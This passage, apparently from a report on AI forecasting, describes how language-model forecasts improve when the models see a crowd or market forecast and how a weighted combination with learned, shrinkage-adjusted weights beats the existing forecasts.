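| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, and they moved further when they started further from the median. But a fixed weight of one half, which requires no judgement, did significantly better than their revisions.

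Language models, like people, become more accurate when they see the crowd's forecast, but their own forecasts then add less to it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four openly available models on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model. When the models saw that forecast, their Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098. The correlation between the two forecasts rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the potential improvement from adding the model's forecast to the existing one fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. A model that copied the market exactly would match the market's score and add nothing. For this reason, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proposes scoring models by how far they beat the crowd.

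Tiwari and colleagues therefore did not show the models the crowd's forecast, and learned the weights from resolved questions. They estimated separate weights for each source of forecasts, such as a particular market. Because short records are unreliable, they mixed these with weights estimated from all sources together, giving the source's own weights a share of $n/(n+50)$, where $n$ is its number of resolved questions. The best single model's Brier score was 25 per cent worse than that of the existing forecasts, corrected for their past errors, but the weighted combination's score was 3.35 per cent better. On a later set of 1,173 questions the gain was similar in size, but too uncertain to rule out zero.

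The learned weights also depended on how many people had already contributed. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 on the quarter with the most.
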